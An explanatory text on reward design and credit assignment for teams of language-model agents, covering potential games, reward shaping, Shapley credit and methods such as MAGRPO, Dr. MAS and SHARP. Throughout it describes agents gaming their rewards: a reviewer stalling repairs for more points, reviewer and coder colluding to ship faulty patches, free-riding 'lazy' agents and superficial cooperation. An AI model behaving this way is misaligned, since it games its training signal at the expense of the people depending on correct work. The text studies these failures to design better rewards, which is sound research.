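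But P doesn't have to be the team's result. Suppose the planner and coder share a token budget, and each can run a long search of the code base. A long search raises an agent's own score by 2 and costs its partner 3, because the partner runs short of tokens. With h equal to 1 for a long search and 0 otherwise, the rewards are

u(planner) = 2h(planner) − 3h(coder)

u(coder) = 2h(coder) − 3h(planner)

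This is a potential game with P = 2h(planner) + 2h(coder). Learners will reliably end up with two long searches and a score of −1 each, although both would score 0 if neither ran a long search. If the team's result is the sum of the two scores, every step towards the equilibrium lowers it. Games in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off are called social dilemmas.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps. Here the condition applies to whole policies and to the reward an agent expects over the entire run. When agent i switches policy, its expected reward must change by as much as a common function Φ. It follows that each agent's expected reward has two parts:

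Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

where π stands for all the policies together. The common part Φ is the same for everyone, and Uᵢ depends only on what the others do, so agent i can't influence it. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every agent independently follows the gradient of its own reward, they come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². When the agents estimate the gradients from samples, the bound grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerated error multiplies it by 64.

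The theorem covers agents that all observe the full state and store a separate probability for every action in every state, and language models do neither. The equilibrium also need not be the best one, as in the climbing game.

Leonardos and colleagues also construct tasks in which every step is a potential game but the whole task isn't, because actions affect which state comes next. The repair team can run into a similar problem. Suppose the reviewer earns its difference reward in each round as if that round were the last. If its comment is precise, the coder fixes a faulty patch at once and the reviewer earns 1. If its comments are vague, the coder writes two more faulty patches before the correct one, and the reviewer earns 3. The reviewer therefore earns more by drawing out the repair, even though each round's reward looks fair on its own. A difference reward computed on the final result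 removes that incentive.

### The common part and the opposed part

Any two rewards can be split into a part the agents share and a part they compete for:

C = (u₁ + u₂)/2 and O = (u₁ − u₂)/2

so that u₁ = C + O and u₂ = C − O. If a change moves C by ΔC and O by ΔO, the first agent gains while the second loses exactly when ΔO is larger than the absolute value of ΔC. In the token example, a long search by the planner lowers C by 0.5 and raises O by 2.5. The planner gains 2 and the coder loses 3.

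A team reward has no opposed part. It is tempting to conclude that a small opposed part is good for the team and a large one bad, but that is wrong in both directions. Suppose the coder earns a point when the reviewer accepts its patch, and the reviewer earns a point when it blocks a faulty one:

| Outcome | Team | Coder | Reviewer | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch shipped | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
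| Correct patch blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty patch shipped | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty patch blocked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

On a faulty patch, C is the same whether the reviewer ships or blocks it, so the rewards are purely opposed. The reviewer still serves the team, because it earns its point by blocking the patch. On a correct patch, the reviewer earns nothing whether it ships or blocks, so it has no reason to let the patch through.

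Now suppose the reviewer earns nothing for blocking faulty patches, and it and the coder each earn a point for every patch the reviewer accepts. The opposed part is then zero in every row, and both agents gain from shipping faulty patches. This is the collusion case from earlier. Detecting it requires comparing the common part with the team's result, because the split only compares the agents' rewards with each other. The split also depends on the units, since doubling all the reviewer's points changes C and O but not which action the reviewer prefers.

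### What shaping preserves

The hidden-test result arrives only at the end of a run, so trainers often add bonuses for progress. A badly designed bonus invites loops. If the coder earns a point for every visible test it repairs, it can break a test and repair it again. Ng and colleagues proposed potential-based shaping in 1999 to prevent this. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

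where γ is the discount on later reward. Φ here is a score for states, chosen by the trainer, and has nothing to do with the potential of a potential game. Let Φ be the number of visible tests that pass, with γ = 1. Repairing three tests earns 3, and breaking them again costs 3. Over a whole run all the intermediate scores cancel and leave Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the trainer sets Φ to zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(first state) remains, which the agents can't influence.

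Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn. With the others' policies held fixed, shaping shifts an agent's total reward by the same amount whatever policy it follows, so its best reply stays the same. This holds whether one agent receives the shaping bonus or all do. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that if a bonus isn't potential-based, there may be some game in which it changes the equilibria.

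Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). These initial estimates affect what the agents try and what they learn from. They cite two earlier applications in which shaping made the better equilibria more likely. *SAT-MARL* (2020) cautions that shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the trainer's choice of Φ. *ARMS* (2026) reports evidence that, in tasks with rare rewards, more exploration helps agents avoid settling early on poor behaviour.

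The guarantee has conditions that practitioners don't always meet. Shaping and learning must use the same discount. *SAT-MARL* used 1.0 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, and found that the mismatch made little practical difference. The original proofs also assumed that a state's score stays fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) set out to remove that limitation, and *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this later work. *MARS-RA* estimates how much each agent contributes. Because these estimates change during training, it makes the score depend on the time step as well as the state, which gives the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

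Potential-based shaping has no effect when a language-model team is trained with plain GRPO, which scores the whole run and starts all samples in a group from the same state. Over a run, the shaping terms cancel to the same constant for every sample, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can only affect training that learns from intermediate steps, for example through a critic. It also can't repair a bad role reward. If the reviewer earns points for bugs caught, shaping preserves the equilibria of that game, including the one where the reviewer is overly strict.

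### Five conditions under which rewards diverge

A role reward can be written as the team's result G plus an error eᵢ, or gᵢ = G + eᵢ. When agent i changes its action, its reward changes by Δgᵢ = ΔG + Δeᵢ. The agent gains while the team loses whenever ΔG is negative and Δeᵢ is positive and larger in size. The agent's own action never changes the error in a difference reward, but it can in other rewards, and the running example shows five ways this happens.

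A role reward may leave out effects on others. When 80% of patches are correct, a reviewer that moves from moderate to strict catches 0.06 more bugs per patch but blocks 0.20 more correct patches. If its reward counts only bugs caught, the reviewer gains 0.06 while the team loses 0.14. In general, the reward diverges from the team's goal once the harms it omits exceed the benefits it counts. Here that means 0.25p > 0.30(1 − p), where p is the share of correct patches, or p above about 55%. A penalty of half a point per false alarm narrows the range of conflict but doesn't eliminate it, because the reviewer's reward still favours strictness between 55% and 71%.

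The score may also depend on something a partner can alter. Suppose a coder earns one point per accepted patch, and the moderate reviewer accepts 95% of correct patches and 40% of faulty ones. A correct patch then earns 0.55 points more on average than a faulty one. Suppose the trainer also gives a bonus of 0.1 for short patches, and the coder can get it by skipping an edge case, which makes the patch faulty. The coder still earns more by including the edge case as long as the reviewer can tell correct patches from faulty ones. But if the reviewer's own training leads it to accept nearly everything, the advantage of a correct patch falls below 0.1 and the coder starts skipping edge cases. A ground-truth check such as the hidden tests prevents this.

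Even when the score is reliable, a reward can stop serving the team's goal if the partner's behaviour changes. The bug count is harmless as long as most of the coder's patches are faulty, and a trainer who tests it only at that stage will find that more bugs caught means better results. That finding may not hold for a coder that is right 80% of the time. Unless a reward is aligned with the team's goal for every behaviour of the partner, the trainer has to recheck it as the partner learns.

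A shared token budget can make separate rewards diverge from the team's goal even if each role's score measures that role's work perfectly. Suppose a long search raises one agent's score by 2 but lowers each of the others' scores by 1 because it uses tokens they need. In a team of three, the gain and losses cancel out, but in a team of five, the others lose 4 and the team is worse off by 2. The searching agent gains 2 in both cases, so adding agents can turn a harmless reward into a harmful one. Penalizing each agent for the tokens it takes from the others would restore alignment, provided the penalty matches the harm.

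Rewarding agents by rank makes one agent's gain another's loss. Suppose two coders repair different files, and the one with the higher score earns a point. A safe patch always scores 0.7. A risky one scores 0.8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, an average of 0.48. Against a partner that plays safe, the risky patch wins 60% of the time, so a coder earns more by taking the risk even though its file gets worse on average. The coders' rewards always add up to 1, so neither gains by sharing a useful fix with the other. If both coders worked on the same file and the team kept the better patch, the risk would be worth taking, because the better of one safe and one risky patch would average 0.76. GRPO also compares outputs, but they are samples from the same agent, so a high score for one doesn't take reward away from a partner.

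### How much misalignment a team can tolerate

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu ask when several specialised agents need fewer training samples than one agent doing the whole task. In their model, K agents each write one segment of the output, and the reward is the average of K role rewards. The subtasks are independent if each role reward depends only on the prompt and that agent's own segment, and dependent if role rewards also depend on earlier segments, as when the reward for a patch depends on the plan.

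They derive upper bounds on the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy with high probability. For one agent, the bound grows roughly with d/ε², where d is the effective number of trainable parameters. With independent subtasks, the bound depends only on the role with the most parameters, so three roles with d/3 parameters each reduce it to about a third. With dependent subtasks, the parameters of all the roles add up, and the bound also grows by a factor of K², where K is the number of roles. For the same three roles, that makes the bound about nine times the single agent's.

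The K² factor is open to doubt, and may reflect the method of proof more than the dependence between tasks. The proof has each agent in turn maximise the sum of the role rewards up to and including its own, then adds up the errors made at each stage. It does not account for how an early choice limits later agents. Suppose plan A earns the planner 1 but leaves the coder with 0 at best, while plan B earns the planner 0.9 and allows the coder 1. The planner picks A. Neither agent makes an error at its own stage, yet together they get 1 instead of 1.9. Applying the paper's counting argument to all the agents at once removes the K² factor.

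The part of the paper on misalignment concerns a trainer who treats subtasks as independent although they aren't quite. Su and Wu define the misalignment α as the largest gap, over all possible prompts and outputs, between the average role reward R̄ and the true reward R:

α = sup |R̄(x, y) − R(x, y)|

Training on R̄ can overrate the policy it selects by up to α and underrate the best policy by up to α, so the team can lose up to 2α even with unlimited data. Theorem 4.6 therefore requires ε > 2α, and gives the bound

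N = O( [d̃ log(Kγ/(ε − 2α)) + log(1/δ)] / (ε − 2α)² )

Here d̃ is the parameter count of the largest role, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is a constant for how strongly the parameters can affect the output. If the trainer wants to be within 0.10 of the best result and α is 0.03, the denominator shrinks from 0.10² to 0.04², and the bound becomes more than 6 times as large.

Proposition 4.7 says when the team keeps its advantage over a single agent. Ignoring the logarithms, which the full condition includes as a second ratio, the requirement is

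d̃/d ≤ (1 − 2α/ε)²

With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.03, the largest role can have at most 16% of the single agent's parameters. Three equal roles have 33% each, so α would have to be below about 0.021.

These results compare upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a team needs fewer samples. A small α guarantees that the team loses little, but α is a crude measure of alignment. It takes the worst case over every possible output, so one patch that gets full role rewards but fails the hidden tests sets α to 1, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. A large α also doesn't show that the rewards diverge, since a role reward that is always 0.3 too low gives α = 0.3 even though it ranks every output correctly.

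Su and Wu's experiments are small, and most use single-layer networks on artificial regression tasks with up to four agents. In these experiments, specialised agents learned faster on independent subtasks and a single agent learned faster on dependent ones, and the gap grew as they added agents. When each output depended only weakly on the earlier ones, the two approaches did about equally well. Su and Wu found the same pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, where the independent task was a set of unrelated questions and the dependent task had one agent think about a problem before another solved it. The repair team looks much more like the dependent case.

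### Learning role rewards that stay aligned

Researchers can try to learn an aligned reward instead of designing it by hand. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that combine language models with tools and other components. Each component has its own reward function, which scores the component's output given its input. A single 8-billion-parameter language model computes all the scores, with a small separate output layer for each component.

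To train the reward for the planner, say, Optimas would run the system up to the planner, sample two plans for the same bug report, and let the later components finish the job from each plan several times. The plan with the better average result counts as the preferred one. The reward model then learns from many such pairs by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where r is the learned score and σ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss is small when the preferred output scores much higher. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal solution ranks a component's outputs by their expected effect on the final result. That is alignment in the sense defined earlier, but only with the other components as they currently are.

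Changing one component can make the rewards for the others outdated. Optimas picks one component at random, improves it in a few small steps using its learned reward, and tests the whole system on 20 validation examples. It keeps the change only if the final result improves, and then updates the reward models on a small batch of new comparisons. Wu and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that this converges to a point where no change to a single component would help. The climbing game's equilibrium at 7 is also such a point.

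The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 77.96% of the time on average over five tasks. GPT-4o, judging with 20 examples in its prompt, scored 49.52%, no better than guessing. On the coding task, the learned rewards scored 90.57% and GPT-4o scored 42.45%. Wu and colleagues also optimised one component in each of two systems using reward models of varying accuracy, and the more accurate models usually led to better final results. This is fairly direct evidence that alignment matters, although the learned rewards still ranked more than one pair in five incorrectly. The validation test catches some of those mistakes, but it uses only 20 examples, so a single answer changes the score by 5 percentage points.

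Optimas improved the final result on all five tasks, with a reported average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative. Two of the five gains were not calculated against the strongest alternative in the paper's results. Using the strongest alternative for every task lowers the average to about 10.6%. The coding system consists of a code generator, a test generator and a second code generator that writes the final program. Its pass rate rose from 36.67% to 38.92%, a gain of between one and two problems out of 70. Optimas changed only the prompts in that system. It used reinforcement learning on model weights in only one of the five systems, a product recommender, where accuracy rose from 21.21% to 24.24%, or about three more correct answers out of 99.

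One of the alternatives rewarded each component for producing text similar to outputs from more successful runs. This role reward was plausible but misaligned, because a patch can closely resemble a working one and still fail. On three of the five tasks, the system ended up worse than with no optimisation, and its pass rate on coding fell from 36.67% to 27.78%.

Learned rewards also inherit any flaw in the team's score. On a question-answering task, the reward model learned to score short answers higher, and the component's optimised prompt included an instruction to keep its output brief. Wu and colleagues trace this to the task's metric, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference and penalises extra ones. The role reward was well aligned with the score, but that does not show that shorter answers were more useful to readers.

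## How is credit for a joint result divided among language-model agents?

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, or each message, contributed to a joint result. When a planner, a coder and a reviewer are all trained on the result of the hidden tests, every output in a run gets the same advantage. Suppose the planner names the wrong file, but the coder notices, repairs the right one, and the tests pass. The update then makes the bad plan more probable along with the good patch. If instead the reviewer spots a real bug, but the coder fails to fix it and the tests fail, the update makes the good review less probable.

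These mistakes average out over enough runs, because good reviews turn up in successful runs more often than bad ones do, but this can take many runs. If a good review raises the chance of passing from 45% to 55%, 45% of good reviews still end up in failed runs. A trainer comparing the two pass rates would need about 200 runs with each kind of review before the expected difference was twice its standard error, and GRPO often samples fewer than ten runs per task.

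### Lazy agents

Poor credit assignment can also teach an agent to contribute nothing. Suppose the planner starts writing finished code into its plans. The coder usually passes the tests when it copies this code, but does worse at first and gets negative advantages when it works out its own solution. So the coder learns to copy and gets less and less practice at coding. This is free-riding, and researchers call such an agent lazy.

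*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a training framework with two language-model roles. A meta-thinking agent breaks a maths problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two share weights and take turns, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what its partner had written. This surprised the researchers because, when agents take turns, a useless message also misleads the agent that reads it next.

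To measure each agent's influence, researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

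Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's loss, which divides the contribution of each turn by the number of turns in the run so that long runs don't dominate the update. If two successful runs both have an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a run of two turns and 1/6 in a run of six. They prove that when two runs start the same way and earn the same reward, the shorter one has the larger effect on the update, unless the undivided contribution of a turn in the longer run is bigger by at least the ratio of the lengths, which is three in this example. Early in training, runs with blank or copied replies were shorter, so their successes had more weight in the update.

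This explanation is incomplete because dividing by T magnifies the penalty for short failures as well as the reward for short successes. By the paper's own formula, each turn gets −1/2 in the short failed run and −1/6 in the long one, contrary to its claim that the short run gets the milder penalty. If lazy and active runs succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. The division favours laziness mainly when lazy runs already succeed more often, which is plausible early on, while long exchanges still confuse the agents.

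The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two kinds of credit. The first is for a step's influence on the next one. The trainer hides the step, measures how much this changes the probability of the next step, and averages the result over similar steps in other runs. The second is for restarts, in which the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and begins again. A restart earns +1 if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

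| Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.43% | 62.49% |

Without the remedy, the two-agent team did worse on average than one agent trained alone. When Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, accuracy on OlympiadBench fell from 52.34% to 47.85% with the division by T left in, to 45.31% without the credit for influence, and to 50.58% without restarts. The credit for influence mattered at least as much as the correction to the loss, which suggests the division was only part of the cause. Differences on the smallest benchmarks mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop there from 20.00% to 13.33% is a difference of two correct answers.

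An agent can also be influential without being useful. For example, a coder that sends the reviewer looking in the wrong place strongly influences the next review. Dr. MAMR relies on the reward for the final answer to discourage this, but both agents still receive that same reward.

### Counterfactual baselines and value decomposition

Credit assignment was an active topic in multi-agent learning well before language models. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. A central critic estimates Q, the result the team can expect given what every agent does. COMA then compares an agent's action with the average over everything that agent might have done instead:

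Aᵢ = Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(b, a₋ᵢ)

a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i takes action b. Suppose the coder has written a faulty patch. The critic estimates a 60% chance of success if the reviewer sends the patch back with comments, and zero if the reviewer accepts it. If the reviewer does each half the time, the baseline is 0.3 and sending the patch back gets an advantage of +0.3. That advantage stays the same even if the coder then gets the fix wrong and the run fails. COMA resembles a difference reward, but it uses an average over the agent's possible actions instead of a fixed default, and a learned critic estimates the results.

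In value decomposition, each agent instead learns a value Qᵢ for its own actions, and training fits a combination of these values to the team reward. Value decomposition networks, or VDN (Sunehag and colleagues, 2018), add the values together. QMIX (Rashid and colleagues, 2018) allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. With either method, if each agent picks the action it values most, their joint choice also maximizes the combined value. But this only works if an agent can rank its actions without knowing what its partner is doing. In the climbing game it can't, because streaming is the coder's best choice when the planner uses streaming and its worst when the planner uses batch.

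These methods don't carry over easily to language models. COMA averages over every possible action, and nobody can list every possible patch. Liu and colleagues argue that central critics and the networks that combine values scale poorly to such large sets of actions. The central critic that the same group tested in 2026 predicts only the team's reward. It therefore avoids COMA's average, but it doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's.

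### MAGRPO keeps the joint reward

MAGRPO, the adaptation of GRPO to teams described earlier, doesn't divide credit among the agents at all, since they all share one advantage. In tasks with several turns, the trainer computes this advantage separately for each turn t. For joint output g, it adds up the team's rewards from that turn onwards and subtracts the average over all G joint outputs in the group:

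Aₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ = Rₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ − (1/G) Σ Rₜ

This makes credit a little finer over time, because an output gets no credit for rewards that came before it.

Liu and colleagues prefer a joint reward because dividing it can create a conflict. Suppose a planner and a coder can each share notes or withhold them. The team earns 10 if both share, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A trainer might split the 10 equally but split the 7 unequally, giving 1 to the agent that shares and 6 to the one that withholds. Each agent then earns more by withholding if its partner shares (6 instead of 5) and by sharing if its partner withholds (1 instead of 0). The agents therefore settle on only one of them sharing, and the team earns 7 instead of 10. This example adapts a two-action table in the paper and uses the same payoffs.

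The writing experiments used two models with 1.7 billion parameters each. In one task, the models wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. In the other, they wrote the two halves of a paper's introduction from its abstract. The reward measured the lengths of the texts, their overlap in vocabulary and their use of transition words. On summaries, the trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single 4-billion-parameter model and 23.2% for an untrained pair. On introductions, the trained pair reached 93.1%, but an untrained pair in which one model read the other's text first reached 87.7%. The trained pair also produced text about three times as fast as the single model, because its two models write in parallel. These results are weak evidence of cooperation, because none of the alternatives had been trained on the reward and the reward does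 not measure whether a summary is accurate.

The coding experiments include a fairer comparison, between the helper and main coder described earlier, with 3 billion parameters each, and a single 7-billion-parameter model also trained with GRPO. The reward has four levels: defining both functions, writing code that parses, passing the tests, and a bonus for using the helper properly in the main function. A level counts only if the code satisfies all the levels below it.

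| Share of tests passed | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Single 7-billion-parameter model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. Liu and colleagues assembled CoopHumanEval from problems that divide naturally into two parts. With a single turn, the pair beat the trained single model only on CoopHumanEval. With several turns, the pair did better on both sets, but it also received error reports that the single model didn't get.

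The bonus for using the helper discourages one kind of laziness, in which the main coder writes the whole program and ignores its partner. The score for cooperation rose from 22.7% to 83.4% on HumanEval. However, the bonus can encourage superficial cooperation. Some HumanEval problems are too simple to divide, and Liu and colleagues report that these pushed the agents towards writing main functions that merely wrap the helper.

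### One baseline for every role

Roles that share a reward may still appear in different runs. Suppose the repair team has a debugger that it calls only when something goes wrong. Out of ten runs on the same task, nine pass and one fails, so the average reward is 0.9. The team calls the debugger once in each of two successful runs and three times in the failed run, so the average reward over the debugger's five outputs is 0.4.

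Ordinary GRPO subtracts 0.9 from every reward and divides by the overall standard deviation of 0.3. The debugger's two outputs in successful runs get +0.33 each, and its three in the failed run get −3 each. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, worked out how this affects the size of an agent's gradient, the quantity that sets its update. Apart from a correction term that they expect to be small, the average squared gradient of agent k grows by the factor

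(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward over all runs, and μₖ and σₖ² are the same quantities over agent k's own outputs. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the variance is the mean times one minus the mean. For the debugger this gives (0.24 + 0.25)/0.09, or about 5.4. A typical gradient is thus about 2.3 times as large as it would be with the debugger's own mean and variance. Occasional large updates of this kind can wreck what an agent has already learned.

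The remedy is to standardise each agent's rewards with its own mean and standard deviation:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The debugger's outputs now get +1.22 in successful runs and −0.82 in the failed one, and the factor becomes exactly 1. The remedy changes nothing if a team calls every agent exactly once per run, because each agent's mean and variance then equal the overall ones. It matters for teams that skip roles or call them repeatedly, as the repair team does when the reviewer sends a patch back.

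Feng and colleagues tested this on two teams. For maths, a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or asked for another attempt. For questions that required searching, a verifier decided whether to call a search agent or an agent that wrote the answer. They trained each team both with shared weights and with separate weights. The figures below are accuracies averaged over 16 attempts at each question, then over the benchmarks for each task.

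| Task and model | Weights | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 billion parameters | Shared | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Maths, 4 billion parameters | Separate | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Maths, 8 billion parameters | Shared | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Maths, 8 billion parameters | Separate | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3 billion parameters | Shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, 3 billion parameters | Separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
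| Search, 7 billion parameters | Shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Search, 7 billion parameters | Separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The paper's main relative gains are 5.6% for maths and 15.2% for search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Three-quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where ordinary GRPO had failed and the team had stopped calling the search agent. In the other three search settings, the average gain is below 2 points. Dr. MAS therefore seems to help more by preventing occasional training failures than by improving training that already works.

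In the setting where GRPO failed, Feng and colleagues also tested each half of the remedy alone. Using each agent's own mean with the overall standard deviation gave 39.1%. Using the overall mean with each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from using the agent's own value for both. Most of the benefit therefore came from scaling the updates with each agent's own standard deviation.

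The updates still have the same goal. All agents receive the same reward for the run, so a good review in a failed run still gets a negative advantage, though a better-scaled one. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems that Dr. MAS leaves unsolved.

### Dividing credit by Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and record how much the result improves when each one joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average improvement over all the orders in which the team could have formed. For a planner and a coder, with v standing for the result that a given group achieves while any absent agent follows a default behaviour, and with v set to 0 when both are absent, the coder's value is

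φ(coder) = ½ v(coder alone) + ½ [v(both) − v(planner alone)]

The Shapley value divides a team's result among its agents so that their shares add up to the whole. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and an agent that never makes a difference gets none. It is the only rule with these properties under which an agent's credit for two tasks combined equals the sum of its credit for each task.

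This rule resolves the conflict over sharing notes. If withholding is the default, each agent gets 5 when both share, while an agent that shares alone gets 7 and its partner gets nothing. Sharing then gives an agent a higher reward than withholding, whatever its partner does.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose to carry such credit down to single messages. After a successful run, the trainer computes each agent's Shapley value φᵢ. A judge, which may be a language model, then labels each of the agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthers or works against the agent's overall contribution. Message t gets the reward

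rᵢₜ = φᵢ [1/kᵢ + λ(sᵢₜ − s̄ᵢ)]

where kᵢ is the number of messages the agent wrote, sᵢₜ the label, s̄ᵢ the agent's average label, and λ a constant of at most ½. If a reviewer with a value of 0.3 writes three messages with the labels +1, 0 and −1, and λ is ½, they earn 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05. The total is still 0.3.

When a run fails and leaves no result to divide, the trainer looks for the first message that put the run off track and pairs it with a better alternative, so that the model learns to prefer the alternative. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn an agent credit. To reduce the number of checks, Yang and colleagues search for the first error by repeatedly halving the run, which takes about four checks for 16 messages. But this method is only sure to find the first error if the run stays off track afterwards. If a later message temporarily repairs the run, the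 search may find a later error instead.

Yang and colleagues prove that the rewards for all messages add up to the team's result and stay within fixed bounds. They ran no experiments. They also claim that agents can't gain by duplicating each other's work or undermining each other, but this isn't true in general. If two agents can each do the whole job alone, each adds everything when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so each gets half the credit even though only one was needed.

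Shapley credit can reward a coder for ignoring the plan. Suppose a coder that relies on the plan succeeds 90% of the time with the planner and 10% without, while a coder that works from its own reading of the bug report succeeds 80% of the time with the planner and 70% without. The planner achieves nothing alone. Relying on the plan then gives the coder a credit of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.50, and ignoring it gives ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.75. The coder gets more credit for ignoring the plan, even though the team's success rate falls from 90% to 80% and the planner's credit drops from 0.40 to 0.05. This happens because Shapley credit gives half its weight to how well the coder would do without the planner, which isn't the team's goal. A difference reward uses only the team's success rate minus the planner's success rate alone, so it ranks the two coders correctly, at 0.9 and 0.8.

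### What the experiments tested

Two systems with "Shapley" in their names have experimental results, but both use something simpler than the Shapley value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and several workers that share one model. A worker's credit is the result of the run minus the result after the trainer masks that worker's part:

creditₘ = R(run) − R(run without m)

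SHARP leaves out one agent at a time instead of averaging over every possible group, which makes its credit term a form of difference reward. The planner's credit is proportional to the average credit of its workers, with negative values counted as zero. SHARP adds these terms to the shared reward for a correct answer and a reward for valid tool calls, then standardises the total separately for each agent, much as Dr. MAS does.

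With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four search and reasoning benchmarks. The strongest alternative, a planner–worker system called MATPO that gives every agent the shared reward, averaged 30.81%. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. Accuracy was 47.60% when only the planner received credit and 48.00% when only the workers did. Most of the improvement therefore appeared only when both roles received credit.

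In the same measurements, one worker rarely decided the result. After training with SHARP, 12.96% of calls to workers had positive credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and the remaining 83% or so made no measurable difference. Some of this last group may still have been useful, because leaving out one agent at a time undervalues redundant work. If two workers find the same fact, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so both get zero credit. The planner's credit has a similar flaw, because the planner can get more credit for sending one worker to find a fact than for sending two to check it.

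*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts self-interested agents to estimate their contributions and negotiate payments, without training any weights. In one test, an agent has to pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave a room and collect 10. The joint gain is 9, so each agent's Shapley value is 4.5, and the agent that escapes should pay its partner 5.5. Agents without negotiation consistently failed to cooperate, and agents with ordinary negotiation succeeded only sometimes. Agents using the full method cooperated and split the gain roughly according to their Shapley values.

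Their formula for a finished task puts the same number, the agent's contribution to the full team, into every term of the Shapley average. The weights in that average sum to one, so the formula returns this number. In the lever example, it would give each agent 9, for a total of 18, when the pair has only 9 to share. The agents would therefore still have to settle the actual split by negotiation.

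Hua and colleagues also compared the payments in a simulated software company with a range calculated from each role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Over two projects with six roles each, 7 of the 12 payments fell within this range. On one project the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, although the top of its range was 11.7%, while the programmer received less than the bottom of its range. These tests examined whether agents can agree on a fair division, but not whether training on such a division would improve their work.

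### The price of finer credit

To find out what would have happened without an agent, the trainer has to run part of the task again. For three roles, a full Shapley calculation covers eight groups of agents, including the full team and the empty one. The trainer already has the full team's result and can reuse the empty team's for every run of the same task, so each run needs six replays. For ten roles there are 1,024 groups. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling random joining orders instead, but 20 orders of ten agents still take about 200 replays. Leaving out one agent at a time takes only ten. SHARP masks one worker and keeps the other agents' work as it was. This takes less computation but has the weakness described earlier for a deleted plan, because whatever the others wrote in response is still there.

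A single replay is also noisy. If the coder succeeds half the time with a given plan, two independent attempts will have different results half the time, even when the omitted agent made no difference. Fixing the random seeds helps only while the texts stay the same, and they usually diverge soon after an agent is removed. Because Shapley credit takes so much computation, Yang and colleagues recommend it for later calibration rather than early training, and suggest teaching a small model to predict it. That model can become less accurate as the agents change, so it needs new replays from time to time.

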